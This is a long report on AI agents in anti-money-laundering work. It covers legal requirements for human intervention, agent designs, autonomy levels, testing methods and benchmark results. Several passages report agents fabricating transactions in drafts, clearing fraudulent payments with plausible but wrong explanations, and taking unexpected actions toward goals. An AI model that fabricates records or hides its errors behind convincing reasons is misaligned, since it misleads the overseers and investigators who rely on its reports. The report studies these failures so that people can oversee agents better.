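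Article 76(5) permits automated decisions, including those that involve AI, on three conditions. The system may use only data that the firm obtained through its customer checks and monitoring. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, unless it concerns a suspicious activity report. Certain decisions also need "meaningful human intervention". The table combines that article with the regulation's rules on reporting and outsourcing.

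| Step | Position in the EU from July 2027 |
|---|---|
| Closing an alert as innocent | Not on the list of decisions that need human intervention |
| Increasing or reducing the checks on a customer | Needs meaningful human intervention |
| Accepting, refusing or dropping a customer | Needs meaningful human intervention |
| Sending a suspicious activity report | The compliance officer sends it |
| Approving the criteria for detecting suspicious activity | The firm can't outsource it |

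An agent could therefore close the food truck owner's alert by itself. If it found no explanation for the office worker's cash, a person would have to be involved in any decision to move that customer to enhanced checks. The article covers decisions to accept customers as well as to refuse them, which could cause problems for banks that open accounts in minutes. The large bank in the HKMA's paper has a system that passes or rejects new applications and refers only the doubtful ones to staff. It probably couldn't use that system unchanged in the EU.

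The list omits holding up an existing customer's payment, although a frozen salary can hurt someone more than a refused application. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, still applies, and it restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The AML regulation supplements the GDPR, as Nonnemann explains in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*, so a firm whose agents can freeze money needs to check both laws.

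Many agents search the web, so under the condition on data, a firm would have to show that what they find is part of its customer checks. Firms that pool information to catch launderers may share AI-generated findings only if the process that produced them had adequate human oversight.

In June 2026, the EU's new AML authority, AMLA, addressed automatic case closure in draft guidelines on monitoring. Under the draft, firms should close cases automatically only when automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious activity or other material risk, according to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. This safeguard is weak on its own, because an agent that misses the signs will also report that there are none. The draft also expects firms to test their monitoring regularly and to be able to explain it to the authorities. It calls for human oversight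 of advanced tools "where appropriate", according to A&O Shearman's summary, *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships*. AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December, as Abbott Pugh (2026) reports in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*. The final wording may differ from the draft's, so firms should work from the final text.

European law will also require firms to keep more records of closed cases than American law does. A firm must keep its assessment of possibly suspicious activity, including the facts it considered, for five years after the customer leaves, whether or not it files a report. When the financial intelligence unit asks for information, the firm normally has five working days to answer, and in urgent cases may have less than 24 hours. Someone on a small team therefore has to be able to find an agent's old case and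 understand it quickly.

A firm that outsources AML tasks, including to a vendor of AI agents, remains fully liable for what the provider does. It must notify its supervisor before the work starts and be able to show that it understands the reasoning behind the provider's work. It can't outsource the decision on a customer's risk profile. This could be a problem for vendors that offer agents in place of Level 1 analysts if their agents also set risk ratings. AMLA's guidelines on outsourcing are due only on 10 July 2027, the day the regulation starts to apply.

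### Whether AML monitoring is "high-risk" AI

Ordinary AML monitoring almost certainly isn't high-risk under the AI Act (European Union, 2024). The Act imposes its heaviest duties, including human oversight, on the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. In finance, the list covers credit scoring of individuals, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. It does not mention AML monitoring, and the credit scoring entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The Act's preamble also excludes financial intelligence units' administrative analysis under AML law from the high-risk category for law enforcement.

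Some related uses are more likely to fall under the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems. A bank that reused an AML risk score to decide who gets a loan could bring that score under the list's entry on credit. The entry on AI that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour at work could well cover an agent that reads traders' messages. Matching new customers' photographs against a watchlist, as one digital bank in the HKMA's paper does, raises questions under the Act's rules on biometric identification. A separate EU standard on market abuse, Delegated Regulation 2016/957, requires "an appropriate level of human analysis" when firms look for suspicious trades and orders.

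The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk obligations, so firms have more time to prepare than they expected.

### Personal liability in Britain

In the United Kingdom, the greatest personal risk falls on the nominated officer, whom most banks call the money laundering reporting officer. Employees take their suspicions to this officer. Under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, the officer must consider each one in light of the information available to the firm and decide whether there are grounds for suspicion. If there are, the officer must report to the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable. Failing to do so is a crime under section 331 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, with a maximum sentence of five years. An officer who had reasonable grounds for suspicion can be convicted even if they suspected nothing, so one who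 accepted an agent's recommendations without reading the evidence would have a poor defence.

This offence applies only if the information reaches the officer through a colleague's report. When an agent wrongly closes an alert and nobody else sees it, the officer has received no report, and the agent can't commit a crime. The error then looks like a failure of the firm's systems, and attention turns to whoever set them up.

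The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms' conduct, can also pursue those people. Under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can fine a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in the manager's area of responsibility and the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Senior managers include the reporting officer, the chief executive and others who might approve the use of agents. In 2016 the FCA fined Steven Smith, the former reporting officer at Sonali Bank's British arm, £17,900 and banned him from such jobs.

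Reasonable steps for someone overseeing agents probably include testing the agents before use, sampling the cases they close and acting on the results. A manager who asked in writing for more reviewers is in a much better position than one who accepted the vendor's accuracy figures.

### Hong Kong's supervisory expectations

The HKMA's June 2026 paper on AI in AML is guidance and creates no new offences. Under it, senior management and the board remain responsible where AI influences risk assessments or decisions. They must be able to explain how the models work, how the bank checks their results, and how it manages bias, drift and excessive reliance on the models.

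The paper also calls for committees of business and control staff, a board-approved statement of how much AI risk the bank will accept, real-time monitoring for drift, and annual scenario tests. The HKMA will track each bank's implementation plan and expects boards to show progress over 24 months. Banks may experiment, but only within "well-defined guardrails".

According to the paper, more than half of financial institutions use AI in their risk functions, but fewer than a third have a fully integrated system for governing their models. Personal liability comes from older law. Under Hong Kong's AML ordinance, an employee or manager who knowingly causes or permits a bank to break its customer-checking or record-keeping duties can go to prison.

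### Adequate resources, but no ratio

None of these jurisdictions sets a ratio of agents to people. The EU regulation requires "adequate resources, including staff and technology", in proportion to the firm's size, nature and risks. The FCA's rules require that the reporting officer have enough resources, authority and independence. The EU wording counts technology as a resource, so a firm can argue that good agents let it manage with fewer people. It would still have to show that its remaining staff are adequate.

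More detailed rules on staffing are unlikely to change this much. The EU regulation gave AMLA until 10 July 2026 to issue guidelines on what firms should consider, such as their size and complexity, when deciding how many staff to allocate to compliance. The guidelines are not meant to set a fixed number. A legally required ratio of staff to agents would work poorly anyway, since a bank can change its number of agents without changing the work.

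The decisions that the law reserves for people do set a minimum staffing level, though. Suppose a European bank accepts, refuses or drops customers, or changes their level of checks, 6,000 times a month. If a person needs ten minutes to consider each decision properly, that takes 1,000 hours a month, or just over six full-time staff. Agents might shorten the ten minutes, but they can't reduce it to almost nothing if the human intervention is to be meaningful.

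### What "meaningful" would have to involve

The AML regulation gives the purpose of meaningful human intervention, which is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, but doesn't define it further. It also leaves open whether a person must act on every decision or only be able to step in. The first reading seems more likely because the AML regulation makes intervention a condition of the decision itself, while the GDPR gives people a right to obtain it after certain automated decisions.

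In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions under the GDPR, European data protection authorities said human review should be more than "a token gesture". They expected the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. British law has had a similar rule since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Levitina (2024), writing about European law, goes further and argues for standards covering the knowledge and even the moral character of the people who intervene.

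An agent's output may legally count as a decision even if it is called a recommendation. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent that recommends closing an account may in effect have made the decision if staff nearly always follow its recommendations. The penalties can be large. Meelo's *Automated decisions in KYC* (2026), a vendor's article, reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts without real human intervention. Deactivating a driver's account is much like closing a bank customer's account.

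Suppose an agent recommends refusing a new customer because of a news report about fraud. An overseer who sees only a two-line summary and an approve button can't meaningfully intervene. They would have to open the report, check that it concerns the same person, and see what the agent found in the customer's favour. They would also need the training to judge whether the fraud matters for this account, enough time to do so, and the power to accept the customer without asking the agent's developers. This review has to happen before the customer receives the refusal. The record should then show what the overseer looked at and why they agreed, because a log of approvals alone would look the same if nobody had read anything.

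The AI Act's article on human oversight probably doesn't bind AML systems, but it is a useful checklist. It requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and that they stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. A firm can provide most of these abilities through training and software design, but it is much harder to ensure that overseers still use them after reviewing hundreds of cases in a week.

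### Supervisors with agents of their own

The FCA is also building agents. Prickett (2026), in *UK FCA unveils agentic AI projects*, reports that it is becoming an "agentic regulator", which will use AI to automate more of its supervisory work, analyse what firms do and intervene quickly when it finds problems. A human supervisor can read only a small sample of a bank's closed alerts. With agents, the FCA might be able to review far more of them and compare them across banks. A bank that checks too few of its own closed alerts could then learn about its agents' mistakes from the regulator.

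## Dividing the work between agents and people

The law lets firms leave most alert closures to agents, but it doesn't specify how to organise the agents or which alerts to give them. Most published designs use several agents with one job each. *Co-Investigator AI* explains why its developers abandoned a single-model design for drafting SARs. They gave raw case data to a language model, which did reasonably well on straightforward cases. On complicated ones, it invented transactions and conversations even when instructed to add nothing, and correcting its drafts took up all the time it had saved.

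### One alert, step by step

In an invented example, a customer works part-time at a nursery and has a stated income of $2,100 a month. In six days the customer receives 11 transfers from nine people, $7,200 in total, and then sends $7,000 to a company. The bank's rule for money that leaves soon after it arrives raises an alert. The customer could be booking a holiday for a group of friends, or could be a money mule, someone who passes criminals' money through their own account.

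The first agent gathers the account history, the customer's file and any earlier alerts. It finds that six of the nine senders have exchanged small payments with the customer for years. Some agents choose each search based on the last result. *AMLBench* (2026) describes an agent that traces money across blockchains this way until it submits its findings. Other designs give the model less freedom. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which covers cybersecurity alerts, an ordinary program does all the retrieval and returns the records without interpreting them. A language model can still misread those records, but it can't add invented ones to the file.

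Next, a search agent looks up the company and finds that it is a travel agency that has traded for eight years with no bad press. Using outside services can expose customer data, so the system in *Co-Investigator AI* masks names and other sensitive details before any text reaches an outside language model. The system then restores them in the draft that the investigator reads.

The team then compares the evidence with known laundering patterns. The low income and fast turnover fit a mule account, but the old contacts and the payment references that mention a villa don't. In *Co-Investigator AI*, conventional machine-learning models first estimate which crimes are likely. A planning agent then starts only the relevant specialist agents, such as those for payment speed, high-risk countries and message text.

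A drafting agent recommends closing the alert. Torres and colleagues require every paragraph of such a draft to cite an identified piece of evidence. The draft must also separate evidence that supports the decision from evidence that contradicts it or is missing. In this case, no evidence shows how the customer knows the other three senders.

Ordinary code confirms that the cited records exist and that the transfers add up to $7,200. A second agent compares the draft with the records and finds that it wrongly calls all nine senders long-standing contacts. The drafting agent corrects the mistake.

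The bank's own rule, written outside the agents, lets them close such alerts only if every sender is a known contact. Three of the senders are strangers, so the alert goes to the overseer, who sees that each of them paid $800 with the same reference as everyone else and closes it.

| Step | What the log should keep |
|---|---|
| Opening the alert | The rule that fired, and the version of each model and its instructions |
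| Gathering records | Every query in order, with its result, including queries that found nothing |
| Searching outside | The search terms, a dated copy of each page, and why it seems to concern the right company |
| Comparing patterns | The version of the guidance, the warning signs found, and those the agents looked for without success |
| Drafting | Every version of the draft, with the evidence for each claim |
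| Checking | Each objection and the correction that followed |
| Closing or escalating | The rule that applied and, if a person decided, who it was, what they opened and why they decided as they did |

An auditor should be able to retrace the investigation from these log entries. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) similarly defines auditability as the ability to reconstruct which model outputs, evidence and rules led to an outcome. Handovers between agents need particular care. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) points out that a sub-agent's errors are harder to attribute than a person's. If the pattern agent misreads a country code, the mistake appears later in the drafting agent's text, so the log has to show where each claim came from.

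The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, lists explainability as one of its three pillars for new ways of monitoring. To make a decision explainable, the log has to keep the evidence as well as the agent's written reasons, because those may not be the reasons behind the decision.

### Three published systems

*Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) describes a prototype built in eight weeks with a Danish fintech that was applying for a crypto licence. The prototype covers the whole process, from accepting customers to preparing reports. Fixed rules do the scoring first, and language models then investigate and explain. Permissions and thresholds limit what each agent can do, and predefined handovers pass exceptions to another agent or to a person. The system logs each decision with a rationale.

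The team ran its rules on 816,227 trades in game-related NFTs (digital collectibles) and got 3,055,724 alerts. That is nearly four per trade, partly because the rules check both buyer and seller. In one example, a new wallet had traded repeatedly with the same seller for about $60 to $65 each time, below the threshold for identity checks. The agents concluded that the trades could be a sham and prepared a report for the authorities.

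Axelsen and colleagues evaluated the prototype through walkthroughs. Compliance staff also reviewed its reports against the Danish authorities' template and found them useful. Neither exercise measured how often the agents were right. The prototype escalated few cases at its general risk threshold, which could mean it closed false alerts efficiently or missed a lot of crime.

They also estimate that the system could cut the effort per report by more than 98%, from about two hours. That would leave less than two and a half minutes for the agents' work and the human review combined. However, they call fully replacing human oversight unrealistic for now.

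*Co-Investigator AI* has a narrower purpose. Its agents draft the SAR, a validation agent checks the draft's amounts, dates and names against the original data, and an investigator edits and finalises it. Before release, the developers also used rules and a separate language model to score drafts against reports that investigators had written.

The system's reported time saving of 61% is the investigators' average rating of 3.06 out of five, converted to a percentage, and nobody timed the work. Even if every investigator had given the lowest possible rating, the reported saving would still have been 20%. The 100% for detecting unusual locations is likewise an average rating of five out of five, although *Co-Investigator AI* describes it as perfect accuracy.

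Only Torres and colleagues measured whether their system picked the right alerts. The system requires citations and also runs counterfactual checks, which change one fact to test whether the decision changes. In the holiday example, a check might replace the travel agency with a cryptocurrency exchange. If the agent still recommended closing the alert for the same reasons, the travel agency can't have mattered as much as the draft claimed. Another check removes a piece of evidence and tests whether the agent still cites it.

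They tested the system on synthetic data, including a set of 20,000 alerts modelled on a Danish bank's records. The table uses their results to show how many alerts each method would escalate for every 100 truly suspicious alerts.

| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated | Innocent alerts escalated with them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 78 | 355 |
| Model of the transaction network | 71 | 83 |
| Language model alone | 60 | 134 |
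| Language model with retrieved evidence | 73 | 76 |
| Full system with counterfactual checks | 75 | 67 |

The full system escalates less than a fifth as many innocent alerts as the fixed rules do and only slightly fewer suspicious ones, so it would save a bank a great deal of work. But it fails to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts. It may put some of those in its middle category, "monitor", and dismiss the rest.

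The citations also need careful reading. In the full system, 98% of them point to evidence that exists, compared with 62% for the language model alone. But only 88% of sentences cite evidence that contains the facts they state, so a ten-sentence rationale would have about one sentence with a claim its source doesn't support.

### What a checking agent adds

A checker that sees only the finished draft can judge whether it is coherent but not whether it is correct, so the checker also needs the original records and preferably a different task from the drafter's. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, one agent forms a theory of the alert, and another challenges it from a separate context without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A third agent, the judge, then makes a decision or orders another round of evidence gathering. For a money-laundering alert, the challenger could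 make the strongest case that the customer is laundering money before the team recommends closing it.

Torres and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of checking improves paperwork much more than detection. Adding the counterfactual checks cut the rate of numerical errors from 6% to 3% and the rate of invented policy claims from 5% to 2%, but the share of suspicious alerts that the system escalated rose only from 73% to 75%.

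A second agent that checks the first agent's work may also make the same errors, especially if both use the same model. A firm shouldn't count the second agent's approval as a human review, both for this reason and because European law will require human intervention in some decisions.

### McKinsey's squads and the hardest cases

McKinsey recommends organising agents into squads that mirror the roles in a human team. Some agents read company accounts and documents to identify a customer's real owners. Data agents match a customer's records across systems and retry failed searches. Research agents analyse transactions, counterparties and past alerts. Critic agents review the output and can fix small problems, such as a wrongly formatted input, and rerun the task. A quality agent in each squad should check whether the others completed their work to standard, and people check a sample of the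 squad's output.

McKinsey advises keeping manual work for the most complex cases, less than 15 to 20% of the total. That share is plausible for a mature system, but it makes a poor target. If managers require agents to escalate less than 15% of alerts, they can comply most easily by closing more of the doubtful ones.

Complexity is an incomplete criterion for deciding which cases go to people. Some simple decisions still deserve a person's attention because a mistake would do serious harm, such as leaving someone without a bank account. The criterion also depends on the agents recognising which cases are hard, and they may not.

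Sharma tested a language-model agent on 60 synthetic mobile payments, half of them fraudulent, chosen because an ordinary predictive model had given them middling scores. The agent looked at each payment, its score, the linked accounts and similar past cases, and could answer fraud, not fraud or escalate. It never chose to escalate, and it got 39 cases right. Treating only payments with a score of at least 0.5 as fraud would have got 43 right.

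The agent disagreed with the score in eight cases, each time clearing a payment that the score had flagged. In six of them it was wrong but gave a coherent explanation. With so few disagreements, the difference between the agent and the simple cutoff could easily be due to chance. The agent also ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024 that is far weaker than the models a bank can use now. A better model might well escalate sensibly, but a bank can't assume that without testing it.

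A bank can add an escalation rule outside the agent. Sharma tried one that sends a case to a person when the agent contradicts a fairly confident score. It caught two of the agent's 21 errors and escalated no correct decisions. It missed the other 19 mostly because the agent and the score were both wrong or the score was too close to the middle to trigger the rule. Sharma devised the rule after looking at the same 60 cases, so it may do worse on new ones.

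### Four levels of authority

At the lowest level, the agent *gathers* and summarises the records, and a person reaches the verdict. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) proposes such an assistant for customer checks, which draws its answers from a network of linked records. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes one in live use for finding money mules. A predictive model flags the accounts, a language model explains why each looks risky, and analysts decide. The analysts reported that the explanations made alerts easier to assess and drew their attention to warning signs they didn't usually monitor.

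When the agent *recommends*, it proposes an outcome that a person has to approve, but the approval may not mean much. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which classifies agents by the role left to their users, lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem at this level.

When an agent *closes subject to sampling*, its decisions take effect at once and people re-examine some of them afterwards. This arrangement can also cover actions other than closure. Bretton's *What ‘bank-grade’ agentic AI really means* advertises automatic closure for lower-risk decisions and human review for high-risk work, with more automation as confidence in the system grows. That confidence should be based on the miss rate in re-examined cases, because staff can easily grow comfortable with an agent whose mistakes they never see.

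Finally, the agent can *act alone*, with no regular review of its decisions. People set the policy and intervene if they notice a problem. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) calls its equivalent level "Mind off". In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, Galletti (2026) warns that an agent may take an unexpected action to achieve its goal, and that the resulting weaknesses are hard to spot and can compound as the agent keeps working.

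A bank should set an agent's level of autonomy separately for each action, because the same agent might safely close a sanctions alert but not an account. Safin and Balta distinguish how far an agent acts without human involvement from what its tools allow it to do. A manager's approval doesn't change whether an action can be undone, so a mistaken payment is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it.

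Limits are also more reliable when they are built into the agent's tools than when they are written in its instructions. If the tool that closes alerts rejects any alert about a high-risk customer, the agent can't close one. A bank can also have agents write drafts that take effect only after a separate step, which gives people a chance to discard them.

### Choosing a level for each action

Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, advises banks to establish what agents may do, what happens if they make errors, and who can intervene. Four tests make this more concrete: how much harm missing a criminal would cause, how badly a mistake would hurt an innocent customer, whether the bank can undo the action, and how easily a person can check it. The levels in the last column are judgements based on these tests, and some banks may have reasons to choose lower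 ones.

| Action | Cost of a miss | Harm to an innocent customer | Can the bank undo it? | Can a person check it? | Highest sensible level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | Laundering continues unseen | Almost none | Yes, if someone notices | Quickly for a name match, slowly for a company network | Closes subject to sampling, for simple alerts |
| Freezing an account | Money may leave within minutes | Severe if the freeze lasts | It can lift the freeze, but not undo a missed rent payment | Often quickly | Acts first, and a person reviews every freeze |
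| Ending a customer relationship | Usually small if monitoring continues | Severe and lasting | Only with difficulty | Slowly | Recommends |
| Filing a SAR | The authorities don't learn of a crime | Hidden, and sometimes serious | It can correct a report, but not make the authorities forget it | Slowly | Recommends |

Freezing an account is the only one of these actions where speed can justify letting the agent act before a person reviews the case. A person should then review every freeze within hours. If an agent freezes an account at 11 p.m. on a Friday and the reviewers work office hours, an innocent customer may be unable to use the account until Monday. A bank that can't staff weekends should let the agent hold only the suspicious payment, or set the freeze to expire. Data protection law may further restrict automatic freezes.

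Ending a customer relationship is rarely that urgent, because the bank can watch the account closely while a person reads the file. From July 2027, EU law will require meaningful human intervention in these decisions anyway.

Customers never hear about an unnecessary SAR, so they can't correct the mistake. Agents also make reports very easy to produce. Axelsen and colleagues note that Danish firms filed more than 80,000 in 2023 and that fewer than half received any follow-up. An agent that reported every doubtful case would protect the bank from accusations of failing to report, but it would make the useful reports harder to find. The agent can draft reports, but the bank shouldn't give it a tool to submit them.

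None of the four actions is suitable for an agent acting alone, but smaller steps are, such as sorting the queue, running another search or escalating an alert to a person. At worst, a needless escalation wastes some staff time.

### Whether agents should close alerts

The best argument for letting agents close alerts is that otherwise a hurried person often has to approve thousands of closures. If agents close the simple alerts, that person has time for the difficult ones. Banks already use predictive scores to suppress alerts, and an agent at least leaves a file of evidence that someone can reopen.

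Customers also benefit when agents close cases quickly. FinTech Global reports an example from the vendor Duna in which a German manufacturer applies for an account and one of its directors resembles someone on a sanctions list. The agents clear the false match with documented evidence before an analyst opens the case. Having a person compare two birth dates a day later would probably have added little.

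Agents may also make fewer mistakes than people, as Revolut's US chief executive claims in American Banker. A bank should therefore compare its agents with its analysts, not with a perfect reviewer. If its analysts miss 30% of suspicious alerts and its agents miss 25%, using the agents is an improvement, even though 25% sounds alarming.

The main objection to letting agents close alerts is that wrong closures are hard to detect. A bank soon learns that it has frozen an innocent customer's account because the customer complains, but a launderer whose alert is closed has no reason to report the mistake. An agent that closes too many alerts can therefore appear to perform very well for months, with a short queue, few escalations and no complaints.

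Good explanations don't solve this problem. In Sharma's test, every wrong change cleared a fraudulent payment and came with reasons that a busy reviewer might have accepted. An agent can also repeat the same mistake across thousands of alerts, while analysts tend to make different ones. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of the software company Taktile, similarly cautions that more automation doesn't necessarily produce better decisions, and that firms still need rules, testing and human review where judgement matters (Mills, 2026, *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*).

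These objections rule out letting agents close alerts unless people re-examine a sample of the closed alerts. Suppose agents close 8,500 alerts a month and overseers re-examine 300 of them for 20 minutes each. That takes 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job. If the bank dropped the sample, it would save very little and lose its main way of finding out what the agents had missed.

For a simple type of alert, such as a name match where the birth dates clearly differ, letting the agent close cases while people check a sample is probably better than having people approve every case. This is harder to defend for alerts about networks of companies, where a reviewer might need hours to tell whether the agent was right. The bank can check fewer of those closures for the same money, and each mistake may hide more crime.

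## Testing agents before they close cases

When people check only a sample of the alerts that agents close, they find mistakes after the fact and miss most of them. A bank can catch many of these mistakes earlier by testing its agents in three stages. It first runs the agents on old alerts, then on live alerts alongside analysts without acting on the agents' decisions, and finally lets them close one narrow type of alert while people review every closure.

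### From old alerts to live ones

In a *replay*, the bank gives the agent several thousand alerts that analysts have already decided and compares its decisions with theirs. This costs little, and the bank can repeat it after every change to the agent's instructions. The main danger is that the agent sees the answer during the test. If the file still contains the analyst's closing note or the SAR that followed, the agent can copy the conclusion. A web search can also reveal the answer, for example if the agent is reviewing an alert from March and finds an article about the customer's arrest in June.

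When tested on a past alert, the agent should see only the information that was available on the day of the alert. *AMLBench* suggests a stricter test for its own data, in which the agent receives records in the order they were created and investigates as they arrive. The bank should also keep some alerts from the developers, who will otherwise adjust the agent's instructions to suit the test.

In *shadow running*, the agent receives each new alert at the same time as an analyst. It can read the bank's systems but can't change anything. Its conclusions go into a log that the analyst can't see, because otherwise some of the agreement between the two would come from copying. This stage reveals problems that tests on archived alerts miss, such as a customer database that times out at the end of the month.

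Analysts still do all the work during shadow running, so it saves no time and managers will be tempted to cut it short. How long it should last depends on how many truly suspicious alerts come in. If 3% of alerts are truly suspicious, a bank with 10,000 alerts a month gets about 300 suspicious ones. A small firm with 500 alerts a month would need 20 months to get as many, so it has to rely more on replays.

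Shadow running also can't test everything. Revolut's agents contact customers, for example, and a customer in a shadow test would get the same questions twice. Staff can play the customers, but testing those conversations with real customers has to wait for the next stage.

In a *limited release*, the agent closes real alerts of one type, such as possible sanctions matches for low-risk retail customers, and a person reviews every closure the same day. The bank can now find out whether the closing tool blocks closures for high-risk customers, whether staff can reopen an alert easily, and whether Level 2 can handle the alerts the agent escalates. Reviewers who see the agent's conclusion may accept it without enough scrutiny, so the bank can hide it on, for example, a tenth of the alerts until the reviewer has recorded their own. If the results remain good, the bank can review a sample of closures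 instead of all of them.

### Analysts' old decisions as an answer key

Counting how often an agent agrees with the analysts is the easiest way to score it, but this doesn't catch mistakes that the agent and the analysts share. Suppose a replay contains 300 truly suspicious alerts, of which analysts escalated 210 and wrongly closed 90. An agent that makes the same decisions appears to have missed nothing, although its real miss rate is 30%.

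A better agent might escalate the same 210 and also 60 of the 90 the analysts closed. The replay would count those 60 as false alarms and give this agent the lower score. If the developers keep changing the instructions to raise agreement, they will train the agent to overlook the launderers the analysts overlooked.

The bank needs a better answer key, which it can build by having two experienced investigators re-examine each disputed alert separately, without knowing what the analyst or the agent decided. It makes sense to start with the disagreements, because at least one side must be wrong. But the investigators also have to check alerts that both sides closed. In the example, the agent that copies the analysts never disagrees with them, so reviewing only disagreements would find none of the 90 mistakes.

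A random sample of those shared closures won't contain many mistakes either. If about one in 100 is wrong, a sample of 300 will have about three. The bank can find more by selecting customers it later reported or the police later asked about. It can also plant invented laundering patterns in copies of real customer histories. It will know the correct answers for these, although invented crimes are often more obvious than real ones.

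This work also produces a miss rate for the analysts, which banks rarely publish and many probably don't know. Without it, a bank can't tell whether the agent would miss more or fewer cases than the analysts do.

### A 97% accurate agent that does nothing

Even when the correct answer for every alert is known, overall accuracy is a poor measure of an agent if few alerts are truly suspicious. The table compares three hypothetical agents on 10,000 alerts, of which 300 are suspicious.

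| | Closes everything | Escalates rarely | Escalates freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious alerts escalated | 0 | 150 | 270 |
| Suspicious alerts missed | 300 | 150 | 30 |
| Innocent alerts escalated | 0 | 100 | 970 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 97.5% | 90% |
| Miss rate | 100% | 50% | 10% |

The agent that closes every alert is right 97% of the time because 97% of the alerts are innocent. The agent that rarely escalates has the best accuracy but misses half the crime. Its vendor could still truthfully advertise that more than 98% of the agent's closures are correct.

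The agent that escalates freely has the worst accuracy, but most banks should prefer it. It sends people 990 more alerts than the one that escalates rarely. Reviewing these at 20 minutes each takes 330 hours and finds another 120 suspicious alerts. That is less than three hours for each suspicious alert, which is a good use of an investigator's time.

A bank should report the miss rate and the share of innocent alerts escalated separately. It should also add many more suspicious alerts to the test than a random sample would contain. A random set of 1,000 alerts would contain only about 30 suspicious ones. If the agent missed three of them, its measured miss rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. With 30 misses among 300 suspicious alerts, the range narrows to about 7% to 14%.

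### Bretton AI's test of 14 models

In December 2026, the vendor Bretton AI published L1 AML Bench, which tested 14 leading AI models on 79 first-line alert investigations. According to *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026), a model passed a case only if it made the right escalation decision and produced an accurate record that a firm could defend.

| Model | Developer | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|
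| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 33% |

These are the five best of the 14, and Randall doesn't name the others. Across all 14, 65% of attempts reached the same decision as the human analysts, but only 28% did so with an acceptable record. So more than half of the matching decisions had inadequate reasoning or documentation. Some of those may have been lucky guesses, and an auditor would struggle to tell which.

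Cases with ten or more counterparties had an average pass rate of 13%. All the models failed the same 24 of the 79 cases (30%), which is a problem for a bank that hopes to catch one model's mistakes by having another company's model check its work. The models may have failed for different reasons, though, since a poor record was enough to fail a case.

For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of wrong decisions were errors of judgement rather than the result of bad data. A model could identify the warning signs and still reach the wrong conclusion. Eight of the 14 made the more dangerous error, missing a necessary escalation, more often than they flagged innocent activity.

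The scores don't predict how well an agent would do on a bank's own queue. If about 3% of a bank's alerts merit escalation, an agent could agree with good analysts 97% of the time by closing everything. Agreement of only 65% suggests that Bretton's cases included far more escalations, or far harder alerts, than a normal queue. The set also has only 79 cases, and the gap between first and fifth place is about eight, so a different set could easily change the order. Because the models were scored against human analysts' decisions, a few of the cases that every model failed may have a debatable answer.

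Bretton has a commercial interest in the result because it sells agents for this work. Bretton AI's *AI-native managed services for AML* offers to take over a bank's outsourced case handling at half the price per case. If general models fail most investigations, a bank has a reason to buy from a specialist instead of building its own system. The scores may still be right, but a bank should try to reproduce them on its own alerts before relying on them.

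The published scores also leave out what a bank would normally add to a model: its own policies, examples of past cases, connections to its records and perhaps a checking agent. These can make a real difference, as retrieved evidence did in Torres and colleagues' tests. Randall also reports no score for human analysts held to the same standard of documentation, and 43% would look much less alarming if they passed only 60% of the cases.

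Bretton AI reports that escalations from first-line to enhanced review fell by about 95% at an unnamed fintech using its product. The claim is hard to judge without a miss rate.

In a product update, Bretton AI promises "fewer alerts that need escalation cleared automatically", so the earlier version must have cleared some alerts that needed escalation. The update applies to every screening alert without the customer turning anything on, so a bank that tested the earlier version would need to test again.

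### Patterns across many accounts

Cases with many counterparties are hard partly because the evidence may lie outside the customer's account. Suppose 12 customers each receive $900 on a Tuesday and send $850 to the same account at another bank. Each history on its own could show a friend repaying a loan. Only someone who compares the accounts would see the suspicious pattern of $10,200 passing through 12 people to one recipient.

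Revolut's PRAGMA model can't make that comparison, because it reads each customer's history separately. It works well for fraud. *PRAGMA* (2026) reports that on one fraud task, the largest version had 16.7% higher precision than Revolut's existing model and 64.7% higher recall, the share of fraud caught. But on money laundering, it scored 47.1% lower than the existing model on F0.5, which combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight. Revolut published only relative results. If the existing model scored 0.60, for example, PRAGMA would have scored about 0.32.

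*PRAGMA* gives two reasons for this. The existing model uses signals from the network of accounts, and it already had enough money-laundering data to learn from, so PRAGMA's broad training had less to add. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to PRAGMA, because the researchers left it unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. For the fraud task, they adjusted PRAGMA itself, which improved precision by 23.8% and recall by 13.3%.

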